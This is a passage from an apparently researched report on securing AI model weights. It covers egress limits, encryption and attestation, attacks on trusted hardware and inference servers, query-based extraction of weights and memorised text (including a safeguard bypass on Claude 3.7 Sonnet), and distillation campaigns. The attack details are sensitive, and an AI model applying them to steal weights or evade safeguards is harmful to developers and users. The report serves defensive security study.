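Theft also takes longer with fewer accounts. With 1,000 accounts instead of 200,000, theft through text would take more than a century and theft through images about two years. If every account needed a $20 monthly subscription, 200,000 accounts would cost $4 million a month, or about $25 million for the 188-day theft through text. That exceeds the $10 million budget RAND assumes for all but the most capable states. An attacker could use free or hijacked accounts instead, so a company's sign-up checks also help protect its weights.

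The calculation also leaves out compressing the weights on the company's own servers. Compression would take computing power and memory, which gives the company another chance to notice the theft, although the attacker could spread the work out.

The largest gap in egress limits is that an employee can copy the weights to a portable drive, a case Brown and colleagues leave out. At one gigabyte per second, copying 3.6 TB would take an hour, and none of the data would pass through the gateways. Egress limits also don't cover copies outside the protected network, such as those from which LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked.

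### Recomputing answers to find hidden data

A company can make theft slower by reducing the amount of data that fits unnoticed in each answer. Rinberg and colleagues do this by checking whether the model would really have produced the answer. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get nearly the same answer. An attacker who hides data has to change some of the picks. The check works as follows:

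1. The gateway to the inference servers logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated server with a trusted copy of the model selects a random sample of answers. For each position in an answer, it calculates which token the seed should have produced.
3. It scores each actual token by how likely an honest run would have been to produce it. Security staff investigate answers with large discrepancies.

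Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the server can process the whole answer in one pass instead of token by token. Rinberg and colleagues put the typical gain in throughput at three to ten times. The server also needs to check only a small sample of messages. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in 2 KB messages sends about 500 million messages. If 1% of them contain hidden data, checking one message in 5,000 would still catch about a thousand of those a day.

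The trusted server cannot require an exact match because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how busy they are. This changes the rounding and occasionally the chosen token. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could have come out differently without any tampering. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in those tokens.

Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and the model can choose each from 150,000 options. Without any check, each token could carry about 17 bits of stolen data, so the whole answer could carry roughly 8,600 bits. With the check, perhaps ten positions have two plausible tokens each, so the answer can carry ten bits, one for each of those positions.

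Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check let through less than 0.5% of the information an attacker could send without it. That would slow a theft more than 200-fold, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. The researchers counted every token the check would accept instead of testing a particular attack, so a real attacker would probably get less out on similar prompts.

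The improvement is smaller in Brown and colleagues' scenario, because their attacker could use only a tenth of each answer to begin with. Reducing the hidden share from 0.1 to 0.005 makes the theft 20 times slower, so it takes 3,750 days instead of 188, and the chance of success falls from 83% to 2%. The comparison is rough because the two papers measure the hidden share differently.

The paper gives two false positive rates for this result, 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the main text. If the rate applies to single tokens, a 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms at the higher rate, and one answer in twenty would contain a false alarm at the lower rate. At either rate, a service that produces hundreds of millions of answers a day would have too many false alarms to investigate individually. Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how to combine the scores. Later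 work by Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr addresses this problem by pooling evidence across answers.

The check fails if the attacker controls the server that performs it, alters the logs or can predict which answers it will sample. To protect that server, a company could keep it almost entirely offline or run it on trusted hardware. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot send data in other ways, such as through the timing of answers. They tested prompts from ordinary users, but an attacker might find prompts whose answers vary more even without tampering, which would leave more room to hide stolen data. They did not test images, speech or video, which carry most of the data in Brown and colleagues' fastest thefts.

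Checking a sample also does not stop hidden data from leaving, because customers receive their answers before anyone has checked them. The company could hold every answer until it passes and regenerate those that fail, but it would then have to check all its traffic instead of a small sample, and customers would wait longer.

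## What does encryption protect, and when does it stop protecting?

Limits on outgoing traffic are designed for an intruder who has already found readable weights. Encryption can keep an intruder from reading the weights while they are in storage or on their way to a server. It normally stops protecting them once a server decrypts the file to run the model, and it never protects them from someone with permission to use the key.

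### From storage to the server

A company that encrypts its weights usually needs two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays in a key management service, a separate system that encrypts and decrypts small items on request but never gives out the master key itself. The process works as follows:

1. After training, a program obtains a new data key, encrypts the weights with it and stores them with an encrypted copy of the data key. It then deletes the unencrypted data key.
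2. A server that is about to run the model downloads the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key.
3. The server sends the encrypted data key to the key management service, which checks whether the server's account may use the master key.
4. If it may, the service decrypts the data key and returns it over an encrypted connection.
5. The server decrypts the weights in its main memory and copies them to its GPUs.

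This suits very large files, because the service only has to decrypt a data key of 32 bytes and never handles the weights.

| Where the weights are | State | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Unencrypted | Anyone who controls the machines or can open their storage |
| Storage and backups | Encrypted | Anyone who can copy the files and use the master key |
| Network, on the way to the server | Encrypted | Anyone who can intercept the files and use the master key |
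| Server's main memory | Unencrypted | Anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines |
| Link between processor and GPU | Unencrypted | Anyone who controls the server or attaches a listening device to the link |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted | Anyone who controls the serving software or the graphics driver |

Encrypting the finished model achieves little if an unencrypted copy stays on the training cluster. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, recommends destroying that copy once the encrypted one is ready. RAND advises companies to back up their weights regularly, and each backup needs the same encryption as the original.

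AES-GCM, a common encryption method, can safely encrypt at most about 69 GB as a single message, so a program has to split a 3.6 TB model into at least 53 pieces. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that companies are more likely to exceed such limits with weights than with other data, especially if they use one key for many models.

### Permission to use the key

Guessing a 256-bit key is infeasible. The key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine that had tried 10¹⁸ of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested only about 4 × 10³⁵.

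An attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account can decrypt model weights without guessing the key, so a stronger cipher would not help. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the attacker finds the encrypted weights in the company's storage and looks up which master key protects them. The attacker then adds their own account to the key's policy, which lists the accounts that may use the key. The key management service will now decrypt the data key for the attacker, just as it does for the company's servers.

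The right to edit the policy is therefore as sensitive as the right to use the key. A company can require a second person to approve every edit and bar anyone who can edit the policy from downloading the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key management service offline until a server needs to load one. This is more practical for weights than for a customer database, because a server needs the key only when it loads the model. Training data is harder to protect this way, since researchers and automated jobs open it all day and many more accounts need permission.

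Where the master key is kept also affects who can misuse it. A cloud provider's own key service is easiest to use, but the provider could technically bypass the policy. A company that runs the key service on its own hardware avoids this risk and that of a hijacked cloud account, but has to build and secure the service itself. For its two highest security levels, RAND requires the key to be created and kept inside a trusted execution environment. This is difficult in some current environments because they have no permanent storage.

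A thief can also copy the encrypted files and wait for a leaked key or a better way to break the cipher. This is less dangerous for weights, which go out of date, than for medical details in training data. A flaw in lattice-based encryption would not directly help a thief who holds weights encrypted with AES, because it would not weaken AES. Lattice-based methods such as ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST standardised in August 2024, are meant to protect keys in transit against quantum computers.

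### The gap during use

Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that these methods were not ready for the scale and speed of AI inference. The practical alternative is to decrypt the weights inside a trusted execution environment, which limits the software that can reach them.

NVIDIA introduced this protection for its GPUs with the H100. It works only with a processor that offers something similar, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor runs a confidential virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with a key that neither the hypervisor nor the server's administrator can obtain. The weights in the GPU's own memory are unencrypted, but a hardware firewall blocks access from the rest of the server.

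*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this firewall on an H100 by trying to read, from the host, all 4.2 million positions in the address range through which a server controls the GPU. With the protection off, about 8% returned a value. With it on, almost all returned zero, but 1,042 still returned something else. NVIDIA has not published what most of these positions do, so Gu and colleagues could not tell whether any are dangerous.

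### Releasing the key after attestation

Before the key management service releases a data key, the server has to prove what it is running. This is attestation, and on a server with an NVIDIA GPU it can work like this:

1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. The hardware computes hashes of the software as it loads.
2. The virtual machine asks the GPU for its certificates. These lead from a secret key, which NVIDIA burned into the chip at the factory, up to NVIDIA's own root certificate. The virtual machine checks that NVIDIA has not revoked any of them.
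3. The GPU sends a signed report with up to 64 measurements, mostly hashes of its firmware and settings. The virtual machine compares them with the approved values that NVIDIA publishes, and switches the GPU on for work only if they match.
4. The virtual machine creates a one-time pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt the result. It puts the public key in a report about its own software, which the processor's hardware signs, and sends this to the key management service with the encrypted data key.
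5. The service checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the one-time public key and sends it back.
6. The virtual machine recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory. It encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU and places them in an ordinary area of memory, from which the GPU collects and decrypts them.

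An administrator who watches the whole process should see only encrypted weights and an encrypted data key. They could start a modified virtual machine that saves the weights to disk, but its hashes would not match, so the service would withhold the key.

Attestation identifies the software that started, but that software may still have flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone who relies on it to be able to inspect its source code, build it independently and check that the results match. They also warn that an attacker could start an old version with a known flaw, obtain the key and then exploit the flaw. The company must remove such versions from the approved list. It must also protect the machines that build the software, because malicious code added there would receive a valid approval, as it did in the TanStack attack.

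Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design that keeps the trusted software small. Most of the inference server changes often and never handles unencrypted weights. A separate loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the chips that run the model, and it accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed. Anthropic is also considering limiting outgoing traffic at the loader, where the weights are decrypted.

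Anthropic called this early research and made one large exception. For the time being, it would rely on its computing suppliers to secure their buildings and hypervisors, because not all AI chips fully support confidential computing and methods for sharing encrypted memory with them were not yet well established. A dishonest supplier could therefore still reach the weights.

### What it costs in speed

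Pattern Labs and Anthropic's guide contains no speed measurements, but three other groups have published some. Hazy Research, a Stanford group, built a prototype for private chat and described it in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). For Mozilla-owned Anonym, Wang, Waqas and Smith tested two models on a single GPU in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight B200s, which are newer than the H100, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

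| Test | Conditions | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hazy Research | 32-billion-parameter model, inputs of about 8,000 tokens | Just under 1% more delay |
| Wang and colleagues | 7-billion-parameter model, one H100 | 15.0% less text per second; first token 21.8% later |
| Wang and colleagues | 30-billion-parameter model, one H100 | 17.5% less text per second; first token 27.8% later |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s, well-adjusted software | About 1–3% less text per second |
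| Asad and Grunseid | B200s, software as supplied | 30–40% less text per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% slower |

Wang and colleagues report throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower speed instead of the normal speed used in the table. Their figures are still useful for estimating how much extra hardware a company needs. A service that runs on 100 unprotected H100s would need about 118 to 121 protected ones.

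Software settings explain much of the range. Asad and Grunseid found that calculations on the GPU run at almost full speed, but communication with it slows down. Each instruction from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer because it goes through an encrypted channel. In one test, producing a token for each of eight requests took 181 instructions. With the protection on, these took 2.4 times as long when the software sent them one at a time, but only 4% longer when it recorded them in advance and sent them as one bundle.

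Encrypting the weights adds little delay because a server loads them only once. 140 GB of weights would take 14 seconds at the 10 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in a low figure. They were careful to run each test with and without protection on the same machine, but they measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure. Their introduction describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, which contradicts Gu and colleagues' more detailed analysis. Wang and colleagues left Secure Boot, a security feature, switched off. Together, the tests suggest that a company with good engineers can protect inference and lose only a few per cent of its capacity, while one that just turns the protection on should expect to lose much more.

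### Physical attacks

Intel and AMD designed their protection mainly against hostile software. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked it in *TEE.fail* with a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. They built it for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

The recorded traffic is encrypted, but these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. The researchers matched repeated patterns to recover a secret key that Intel's attestation depends on. They could use it to sign a false report for an unprotected machine. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's check while running the work unprotected.

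False reports are a greater threat to weights than reading a server's memory, because the attacker doesn't have to enter the developer's data centre. An attacker could buy a server of the same kind, extract its key at home and use a false report to request the data key. They would still need the encrypted weights and a way to contact the key management service. A company can block this attack by releasing keys only to individual processors that it knows are in a secure building. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators are introducing lists of approved processors or checks on a machine's location.

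Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot correct the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. A maker may still provide a fix for an out-of-scope attack where one is possible. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another physical attack as outside the company's threat model but lists updates against it from December 2025.

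Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's two highest security levels call for trusted execution environments with protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD don't promise this protection, so the company or its cloud provider has to supply it through guards, locked equipment and checks on deliveries. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers behind Battering RAM, an attack on an older type of memory, thought such attacks might come from dishonest cloud employees, data centre technicians or law enforcement. They also mentioned memory modules tampered with before delivery.

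### Attacks through software, and trust in the manufacturer

Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes how a malicious cloud host can change the firmware that starts a server. The changed firmware skips two commands that should lock the settings for routing memory traffic. The host can then read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. This attack is within the scope of AMD's threat model, which treats that firmware as untrusted.

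Side channels reveal information indirectly, for example through timing or which parts of memory a program uses. TDXRay shows that the memory use of virtual machines under Intel's protection can be traced in fine detail. In its response, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD describes the techniques as already known and out of scope for its own chips, and recommends established programming practices that make code harder to observe. Such traces show which addresses a program reads but not the values there. A model reads its weights in much the same order for every token, so the traces are probably more dangerous for encryption keys than for the weights.

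On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the contents of commands are encrypted but some of the information around them is not. A hostile host can see when certain commands run, and may be able to repeat or skip some of them. It can also interfere with the signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory. These leaks are partial, and none exposed weights. However, weights reach the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed software for running programs on its GPUs, and Gu and colleagues could not establish how well it protects them. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

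A company that relies on attestation also has to trust the manufacturer, which issues the certificates and signs the firmware. An attacker who stole NVIDIA's signing keys, or an employee who misused them, could make malicious firmware look genuine. NVIDIA denies in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs contain hidden access or a remote off switch. Nobody has shown otherwise, but outsiders can't check this properly while most of the firmware is closed.

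### Scattering weights in GPU memory

Many GPUs have no trusted execution environment, and even an H100 keeps weights unencrypted in its memory. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, try to make a stolen copy of that memory hard to use. Serving software normally places weights in long, continuous stretches, in the order in which the model uses them, so a thief who obtains the raw contents can work out where each layer begins. CloakLM disrupts this in three ways:

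- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters the weights across memory in pieces of 2 MB. The GPU keeps a map of where each piece is, so the model runs as before.
- It fills the link between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of memory in continuous stretches fell from 91% to 2%. Jain and colleagues then attacked their own system, CloakLM, by trying different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB with it. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

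In tests, the protection did not slow answers, but it added 9 seconds to loading time for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter one. Scattering the pieces took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. A company can repeat the scattering while the model is running, and doing so once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps had little effect on overall speed.

CloakLM is much weaker than encryption, because the thief still gets every weight and can take months to put them in order. A 140 GB model has about 67,000 pieces, too many to try every arrangement, but if the company built its model on a public one, the thief could try matching each piece to the most similar part of the public version. Brown and colleagues had already found a way to undo a different rearrangement of weights. Jain and colleagues aim only to make theft harder. They tested two known attacks, simulating the one that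 listens to the link, and did not test models above 30 billion parameters or NVIDIA's largest GPUs.

CloakLM also assumes that the server's software is trustworthy. An intruder who controls that software can read the map along with the weights. CloakLM therefore helps most on rented GPUs without confidential computing, against someone who can reach the hardware but not the software.

### Models on hardware the user controls

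A company that puts a model on phones or laptops gives every user a copy. The company can encrypt the file, but the app has to contain or fetch the key, and the device has to decrypt the weights to use them. The device's owner can then use a debugging tool to copy the weights from memory while the app runs. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because the owner can unlock the disk.

The best-known study, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021), examined 46,753 popular mobile apps and found that 41% of those with machine-learning models did not protect them at all. Fairly simple techniques recovered models from 66% of the protected apps tested. If the other protected apps were equally weak, models could be recovered from about 80% of the apps that contained them (41% + 59% × 66%). These were mostly small models for tasks such as recognising faces, so the figures may not hold for today's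 language models. But language models on phones have the same weakness, because the phone still has to decrypt a model before running it.

A phone's trusted execution environment is usually too small or slow for a whole model, so some researchers have suggested keeping only the most sensitive layers there. Zhang, Gong and colleagues reported in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2024) that existing designs of this kind leaked too much when the attacker could start from a similar public model. The safest policy is to put a model on users' devices only if the company can accept losing it.

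Customers' servers are easier to protect, because they can have the same processors and GPUs as a cloud provider's. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a model delivered as an encrypted package that opens only in an attested environment. The developer controls the key and can stop releasing it if the contract ends. This would probably have made the 2024 Mistral leak harder, because an employee who copied the package could not have run the model outside that environment.

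Encryption works less well against a customer who hosts the server and is determined to take the weights. The customer owns the building and has the server for years, so a list of processors in trusted locations doesn't help. Intel and AMD also exclude physical attacks from the threats their protections cover. A developer with a highly valuable model can install the server in a locked data centre that the customer doesn't run, or let the customer use the model only over the network.

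## What can be lost through a running inference endpoint?

An inference server holds unencrypted weights in memory and has to accept messages from outside. An attacker who finds a flaw in its software may be able to copy the weights and customers' conversations. Even an attacker who finds none can open an account and query the model, which yields less information but looks like ordinary use.

### The parts of a serving system

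A request usually passes through several programs:

1. The gateway checks the customer's key, applies usage limits and forwards the request.
2. The scheduler groups requests and sends them to a server with free capacity.
3. The model server turns the text into tokens, runs the model on its GPUs and returns the answer. Widely used model servers include vLLM, an open-source project, and NVIDIA's Triton.
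4. Storage holds the weights, which the model server loads when it starts, and often files that customers have uploaded.
5. Logs record what happened, sometimes including the full text of prompts and answers.

Only the gateway needs to be reachable from the internet. Many of the other parts were designed for private networks where every machine is trusted, so they may accept commands from anyone who can connect to them.

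### Interfaces open without a password

Ray, a system for spreading Python jobs over many machines, has a job submission interface that for years had no login, because its maker, Anyscale, expected users to keep Ray on a private network. Without a login, anyone who can reach the interface can run code on the whole cluster. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had used exposed Ray clusters to build a self-spreading network that mined cryptocurrency. Anyscale added token authentication around the same time, but administrators have to turn it on.

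Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, accepts connections only from the machine it runs on by default. Its interface has no login, so if a user opens it to a network, anyone on that network can use it. In *Silent Brothers* (2026), the security companies SentinelOne and Censys counted exposed Ollama servers. Censys regularly contacts public internet addresses and records which services respond. Over 293 days, it recorded Ollama 7.23 million times, at 175,108 addresses in 130 countries.

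That figure probably overstates the number of machines exposed at any one time, because home internet connections change address and some servers were online only briefly. About 23,000 addresses accounted for most of the sightings. Most of the servers ran models that anyone can download, so there was little reason to steal their weights. A company that serves its own fine-tuned model this way has much more to lose.

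### Unsafe handling of incoming data

A password doesn't help if the server mishandles data before checking who sent it, or if the attacker is a paying customer. Several model servers have exchanged messages between machines using pickle, a Python format that can carry code, so a server that unpacks a stranger's message may run the stranger's code. In April 2025 vLLM's developers published an advisory about a flaw of this kind, which had the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw affected only installations that used Mooncake, an add-on for moving data between servers, but the vulnerable connection accepted traffic from every network the machine had joined.

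Oligo later found the same pattern in model servers from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others. In some cases, developers had copied the unsafe code from one project to another, so fixing the original did not fix the copies.

Attackers can exploit other flaws through ordinary requests. vLLM can accept a prompt as a block of numbers instead of text, and in November 2025 its developers disclosed that a malformed block could corrupt the server's memory and possibly let an attacker run code. In February 2026 OX Security described an attack on vLLM servers that accept video. The attacker sends a broken image to trigger an error message that reveals a memory address, then uses that address in a malicious video to take control of the server.

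An error message was also the starting point for an attack on Triton that Wiz disclosed in August 2025. It worked in three steps:

1. The attacker sends an oversized request. Triton's error message includes the name of a private area of memory.
2. The attacker passes this name to a public feature that lets customers share memory with the server. Triton doesn't check that the area belongs to the customer.
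3. The attacker can now read and change the private area, and can use this to run code.

None of this required a password on a server with default settings. NVIDIA has fixed the flaws.

### Escapes from containers

Companies often run a model server in a container, partly to keep an intruder out of the rest of the machine. But containers share the host's kernel, and the software that sets them up runs with high privileges. Wiz's three-line attack on NVIDIA's container software worked on servers as well as workstations. In November 2025 the maintainers of runC, which starts containers for Docker and many cloud services, disclosed three flaws that could let a malicious container write to protected parts of the host.

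A container escape matters most on a machine that several customers share. If the cloud provider lets customers upload models, one customer can upload a model that runs code, escape from the container and reach another customer's weights.

| Weakness | What the attacker needs | What the attacker could read |
|---|---|---|
| Ray's job interface | A connection to it | Anything the cluster's jobs can open, including weights, datasets and cloud keys |
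| Ollama's interface | A connection to it | Model names and built-in instructions, and the models themselves if the server can upload them to a site the attacker chooses |
| vLLM's messages between servers | A connection to an internal port | Weights in memory, requests in progress and the server's keys |
| vLLM's handling of number blocks or video | Permission to send a request | The same, if the attack gets as far as running code |
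| Triton's shared memory | A connection to its interface | Models, requests and answers |
| Container escape | Control of one container | Files and memory of other containers on the machine |

The researchers who reported these flaws mostly showed what an attacker could do. Attackers did exploit Ray, but mainly for computing power. Large developers also write much of their own serving software, which outsiders cannot examine, so the published flaws are weak evidence of how secure that software is.

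### Prompt and output logs

In January 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it, but it is unknown whether anyone else had copied the logs.

Logs may become training data, but they are easy to overlook because they are a by-product. A thief could also use a log of millions of good answers to train a copy of the model without paying to query it. If the log includes the model's hidden reasoning, it is worth more to a competitor than anything the service sends to customers.

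Keeping fewer logs reduces what can be lost but makes attacks harder to detect. Monitoring for misuse requires past prompts, and the check for hidden data proposed by Rinberg and colleagues requires every prompt, answer and seed. A service that sends 100 million people ten pages of text a day produces about 3 TB of answers daily, or 90 TB if it keeps them for 30 days. One compromise is to keep the full text briefly under tight access rules, and to keep only counts and account details for longer.

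### Hardening the servers

RAND recommends hardened interfaces, isolated environments and access to weights based on people's roles and privileges. For the software described above, that means roughly the following:

- **Expose only the gateway.** Put schedulers, model servers and dashboards on a private network, and scan the company's public addresses from outside to find mistakes. vLLM's documentation warns that its own API key protects only some of its web paths, so the key is no substitute for a gateway.
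- **Authenticate internal connections.** An intruder who gets into one machine should still need a credential to command the next. Turn on Ray's tokens, and encrypt traffic between servers.
- **Switch off unused inputs.** A text service can refuse number blocks, video and links that the server would have to fetch. It should also block requests to load or upload models.
- **Return short error messages.** Keep the details in an internal log.
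- **Limit each server's account.** It should be able to read the one model it serves and nothing else in storage.
- **Separate what is not trusted.** Run customers' models in virtual machines, each with its own kernel, and give containers as few permissions as possible.
- **Block outgoing connections.** This would stop an exposed Ollama server from uploading a model and also slow down an intruder who has found the weights.
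- **Patch quickly.** Drain requests from a few servers at a time so the service stays online.

The last step is the hardest in practice because vLLM changes rapidly. An update can change a model's speed or answers, so engineers want to test each update before installing it. A private network gives them time to do this, but it doesn't protect against flaws that an ordinary request can trigger.

### Recovering part of the weights by asking

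Even a well-maintained server's responses contain information about the model's weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that this information could include the exact weights of one layer, up to a simple transformation.

In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers by a matrix of weights to get a score for every possible next token. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary (in Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, 8,192 numbers compared with 128,256 tokens), so the scores follow a pattern that an outsider can detect.

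Suppose a toy model has four tokens and an internal list of two numbers. One prompt gives the scores (3, 1, 4, 5) and another gives (1, 2, 3, 0). A third gives (4, 3, 7, 5), which is the sum of the first two. Every further prompt also gives some combination of the first two results, so the attacker can conclude that the internal list has two numbers. The scores also reveal the matrix, except that the attacker can't tell how the model mixes the two internal numbers.

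OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to any token. The researchers used the bias to push a few tokens at a time into the top five until they had covered the vocabulary. For less than $20, they recovered the whole final matrix of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

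OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. OpenAI's change stopped customers from using a bias to reveal hidden probabilities. Slower versions of the attack need no probabilities but take many more queries.

For Llama 3 70B, the final matrix would be about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the model. It can't be used to generate text without the other layers, and nobody has published a way to recover those from a large commercial model. The attack is more useful for learning a model's internal width, which companies often keep secret.

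### Recovering memorised training data

Models can repeat passages of their training data word for word, especially passages that appeared many times. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes began to output unrelated text. The researchers compared this text with about ten terabytes of public web data and counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row matched. With $200 worth of queries they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, some containing people's contact details.

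OpenAI then restricted prompts of this kind, but the memorised text was still in the weights. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a well-known book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered nearly 96% of the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced more than 70% without any bypass, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%.

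Famous novels are close to the worst case, because copies and quotations are all over the web, but they aren't secret. A developer has more reason to worry about commissioned examples, and some evidence suggests that these leak too. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted open-weight models with only the markers that normally begin a conversation. The models often produced examples very similar to those used in their later training. Comparing meanings instead of exact words revealed at least ten times as many matches. Commercial services usually add those markers themselves, which makes the technique harder to use on them.

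Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data. They can also use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to guarantee mathematically that no single example has much influence on the model, but this weakens the model's performance. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way. Google's tests detected no memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

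### Distillation

In distillation, an outsider copies what a model can do and leaves its weights alone. It usually works like this:

1. The distiller writes or generates a large number of tasks in a chosen field, such as programming.
2. Many accounts send the tasks to the target model and save the answers.
3. The distiller discards poor answers, for instance by running the code to see if it works.
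4. The distiller trains another model to predict the remaining answers.

The target can also score the other model's attempts, and training then rewards the attempts with high scores. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, gives the most detailed figures. The company counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on network addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In April the White House made similar accusations, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China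 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### The September 2026 warning

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

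According to the advisory, the companies got access through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is. They also used a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations" and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. If a developer blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another.

NSA, CISA and FBI go further than Anthropic, calling distillation the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the public version gives no count of exchanges for each company. Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek doesn't obviously support the agencies' claim. If each of the 150,000 exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 300 million, whereas DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion. But small sets of good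 examples can matter a great deal late in training, and Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service. The number of exchanges alone can't establish how much of a model's ability came from them.

The advisory's dates are also a problem. It says DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but its list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Their answers may have been used to train later versions of V3, but the advisory doesn't explain the discrepancy.

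DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. Its commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

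Moonshot's case shows how hard it is to judge such claims from outside. The advisory accuses the company of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. When a White House official made a similar accusation in July, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company would have had to do everything in 15 days (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

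Two weeks is too short to train a model of that size from scratch, but could be enough for a final round of training on new answers. Anthropic reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Xia's argument therefore makes it unlikely that K3 was built mainly on Fable, but doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable's answers late in training.

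### Hidden reasoning as a target

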